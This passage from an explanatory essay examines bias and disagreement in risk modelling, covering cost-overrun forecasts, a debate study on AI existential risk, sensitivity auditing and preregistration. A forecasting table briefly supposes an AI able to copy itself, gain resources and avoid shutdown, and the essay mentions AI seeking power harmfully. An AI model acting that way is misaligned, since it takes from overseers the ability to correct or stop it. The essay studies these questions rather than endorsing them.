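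But only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the result may depend on a few others. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) say that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When they put those teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that supports the criticism, explains that the analysis compared teams with similar mixes of disciplines. Each of these four was the only team in its category, so it had no team to be compared with.

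Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to change their conclusions. They ran 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a fairly lenient test. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found an effect in only three. The raw averages of the two political camps are close, and the large gap appears only after adjusting for discipline.

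There are too few teams on one side to tell whether politics shaped the models. The wide spread of results is much better established, and it matters for existential risk because even an unbiased modeller can end up on the wrong side of a threshold. The spread also makes bias harder to prove. Suppose a model involves six debatable choices, each equally likely to favour either side. For an unbiased modeller, all six would happen to favour the modeller's own opinion about 1 time in 64, and at least five about 1 time in 9. A critic who examines a dozen honest models should therefore expect one or two to look slanted.

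### Forecasts from people who want to build

The best evidence of biased models in government comes from transport. In *Underestimating costs in public works projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten forecasts were too low. Actual costs were 28% higher than forecast on average, and 45% higher for rail, and forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. Honest mistakes should make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and should shrink with experience, so Flyvbjerg's team concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to get their projects approved.

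Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau offered a more innocent explanation for cost overruns in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls – Deception or selection?* (2013). Suppose two railways would each cost $100 million, and each honest estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. A government that builds whichever looks cheaper will choose an $80 million estimate three times out of four, so it will usually overspend even though nobody lied. The average estimate for the railway it builds is $90 million, $10 million too low. Selection and deception can both occur, and it is hard to tell them apart from cost figures alone.

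Selection could also affect risky technologies. If many companies assess their own systems and the one with the lowest estimated risk launches first, its estimate will probably be too low. Money and status add bias in both directions, since a company gains from a low estimate and a group that raises funds to prevent catastrophes may gain from a high one.

Transport planners can correct for underestimated costs by adding a margin based on what similar projects have cost. Britain's Department for Transport published guidance on doing this in 2004. For rail, planners needed to add 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget. Nobody can calculate such a margin for the launch of superintelligence, because there have been no earlier launches to base it on.

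### Eight weeks of debate about AI

Since outcomes can't correct estimates of AI risk, opponents might try to correct one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the persuasion tournament, and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The participants read background material, argued in an online forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

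Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small shift was not all due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The two sides also seemed to understand each other. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other side's best arguments, the answers largely matched what the other side had written, though a few participants still complained of being misunderstood.

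### Which questions explained the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement and tested the most promising ones. Most would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated how much closer the two groups should expect to be once they knew the answer. The table gives the worried group's median first and the sceptics' second.

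| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk by 2100 if yes | Risk by 2100 if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| Will respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| Will superforecasters change their minds about the risk? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
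| Will US economic growth average more than 4% a year? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

The first question was one of the best they found. The sceptics thought a "yes" very unlikely, but it would make the median sceptic ten times as worried. On average, the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The last question, on AI's effect on growth, would explain none of the disagreement, though people often discuss that effect as a sign of what is coming.

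For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Participants may have expected their peers to do so only in response to important new evidence, which Rosenberg and colleagues think is a more likely explanation than social pressure. Even then, this reliance on peers would be a problem for anyone counting opinions, because ten forecasters who all wait for one another provide less evidence than ten who reason separately.

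On longer-term questions, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the worried and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable within the next thousand years. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived.

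The dispute was therefore largely about timing and what counts as evidence, which a discussion of p(doom) alone would not have revealed. In that sense the formal exercise worked, though it hardly changed anyone's mind. It also showed that people can disagree widely about probability and still agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response, because both were far too high.

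Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued over whether the worried group was biased. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to make a longer argument, so relying on theory need not be a sign of bias. Another agreed that this was probably true but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group has more reason to be biased because its members, if right, are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. The study can't show whether either group was biased. Its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and took recommendations for the worried group from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. A different sample might have changed its forecasts more.

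### Who chooses the inputs

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that the group doing this work is too narrow. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that an influential part of the field shares a "techno-utopian approach", on which a vast, technologically advanced future is valuable and failure to reach it is a catastrophe. On this view, a peaceful civilisation that lasted a million years without advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe, because it would have lost most of its potential. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree, and fear that such high stakes could be used to justify dangerous emergency powers.

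In "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp propose studying how humanity might go extinct separately from the ethical question of how bad extinction would be. They also want the field to learn from mainstream risk assessment, recruit people with more varied views, and let its policy recommendations be decided democratically. In an accompanying post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that colleagues had worried about losing funding if it was published.

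One reply is that concern about existential risk does not depend on this view of the future. Scott Alexander argued in a 2022 essay that concern about a danger likely to kill people now alive needs no appeal to distant generations. Jones's calculation supports this point, since it counts only existing people and still yields a recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety. Another reply is that a public vote can settle how much risk to accept but not how large the risk is. People may also object to a critical paper because they think its arguments are poor, so the hostility that Cremer described doesn't by itself show that funders' views had distorted the field.

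The proposal to separate the two subjects still holds despite these replies. Changing one number about values moved Growiec and Prettner's threshold from 45% to 0.001%, and a reader who sees only the final advice cannot tell how much it depends on such a number. But the separation can never be complete, because someone has to define "catastrophe" before anyone can estimate its probability.

### When authors change sides

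Some modellers have published conclusions that conflict with the views they were known for. Bostrom spent years arguing that safety matters far more than speed, then published an analysis that often favours an early launch. Breznau helped show in 2022 that researchers' views explained almost none of their results, and argued the opposite in 2026. If modellers only defended their opinions, we might expect such cases to be very rare.

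But people can change their minds first and build the model afterwards. Haggstrom points out that Bostrom had hinted at his new position in an October 2025 interview, and sees another possible hint in Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*. It is also unclear how much, if at all, Bostrom changed his mind, since he originally planned to analyse the impersonal view in the same paper.

A modeller's change of position may be only weak evidence that they aren't rationalising. Suppose half of all modellers rationalise. The honest ones contradict their earlier work 20% of the time, and the rationalisers do so 15% of the time, because their opinions sometimes change for other reasons. Learning that a modeller has changed sides then lowers the chance that they are rationalising from 50% to only 43%. The real rates are unknown, and counting famous examples won't reveal them, because surprising reversals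 attract far more attention than papers that agree with earlier ones. A dated record of what the author expected to find, written before the analysis, would be much better evidence that the model had changed the author's mind.

Readers can rationalise even when the author does not. Haggstrom worries that Amodei, who has strong motives to push ahead with AI, will find encouragement in Bostrom's paper. He writes that high intelligence does not reliably protect against motivated reasoning.

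### Auditing a model's assumptions

Andrea Saltelli, an expert on the statistics of models, thinks ordinary sensitivity analysis does too little to prevent misuse, partly because many modellers change one input at a time. Suppose the government in the Launch/Wait example puts the danger at 20%. The table shows what happens if it scores catastrophe at −15 instead of 0, or a successful launch at 7 instead of 10.

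| Change | Launch | Wait | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3.6 | Launch |
| Catastrophe scores −15 | 5 | 3.6 | Launch |
| Successful launch scores 7 | 5.6 | 3.6 | Launch |
| Both changes | 2.6 | 3.6 | Wait |

An analyst who tried each change separately would call the advice robust. The problem grows with the number of inputs. Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010 that with ten inputs, changing one at a time stays within a region covering only about 0.25% of the possible combinations.

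Changing all the inputs together solves that problem, but it still assumes the model is sound. In 2013 Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, which also examines who built the model, for what purpose, and what they left out. An auditor looks for hidden assumptions, checks whether the modeller has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty, and asks whether the calculation answers the right question. For Bostrom's now-or-never model, an ordinary sensitivity analysis would vary the 1,400 years of life. An auditor would also ask why the government could not launch later.

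The evidence for auditing consists mainly of case studies. In one, Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres examined the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change. The review's team had added a sensitivity analysis after critics attacked its choice of discount rate. Saltelli and d'Hombres argued that this analysis did not make the conclusions robust, because other plausible assumptions gave a much wider range of results. Cases like this show that auditors can find weaknesses, but not that auditing leads governments to better decisions. An auditor with strong opinions could also examine an opponent's assumptions more closely than an ally's.

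### Building the model with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each expects. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, write that the method has attracted much enthusiasm in principle as a way to break deadlocks. An opponent should be more likely than a colleague to notice a convenient assumption.

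Opponents may have to compromise on the test, however. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. The AI debate had a similar difficulty. The questions that mattered most to the worried group were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power in harmful ways, so an answer that persuaded one group would often leave the other unmoved.

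*Roots of Disagreement* also covered only part of a decision model. Its participants estimated probabilities but did not agree on a list of actions or score the outcomes. A joint model could include both sides' preferred actions, such as a treaty and an early launch with better testing, and calculate which is best under each side's values. If the same action came out best for both, they would not need to agree on p(doom). Nobody has yet shown that opponents who build such a model make better decisions, but they could at least find out whether they disagree about what to do.

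### Fixing the threshold first

Kent wanted governments to fix the acceptable risk from colliders in advance, and medicine offers some evidence that such commitments help. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by an American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it makes it harder to present a failed trial as a success by switching the main outcome afterwards.

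Committing to a plan in advance does less to reduce differences between honest researchers. The 73 teams in the immigration study also wrote down their plans before running their models, and their results still ranged from negative to positive. A plan stops a researcher from switching methods after an unwelcome answer, but different researchers can still plan to use different methods.

A fixed threshold can also shift the pressure to the risk estimate. NASA's official risk figure for the Shuttle, for example, matched the reliability that managers required instead of the launch record. Someone other than the developer should therefore estimate the risk, and the government should set both the threshold and the method beforehand. Otherwise it could look at its advisers' estimates and then choose the average or the median, depending on which gave the advice it wanted.
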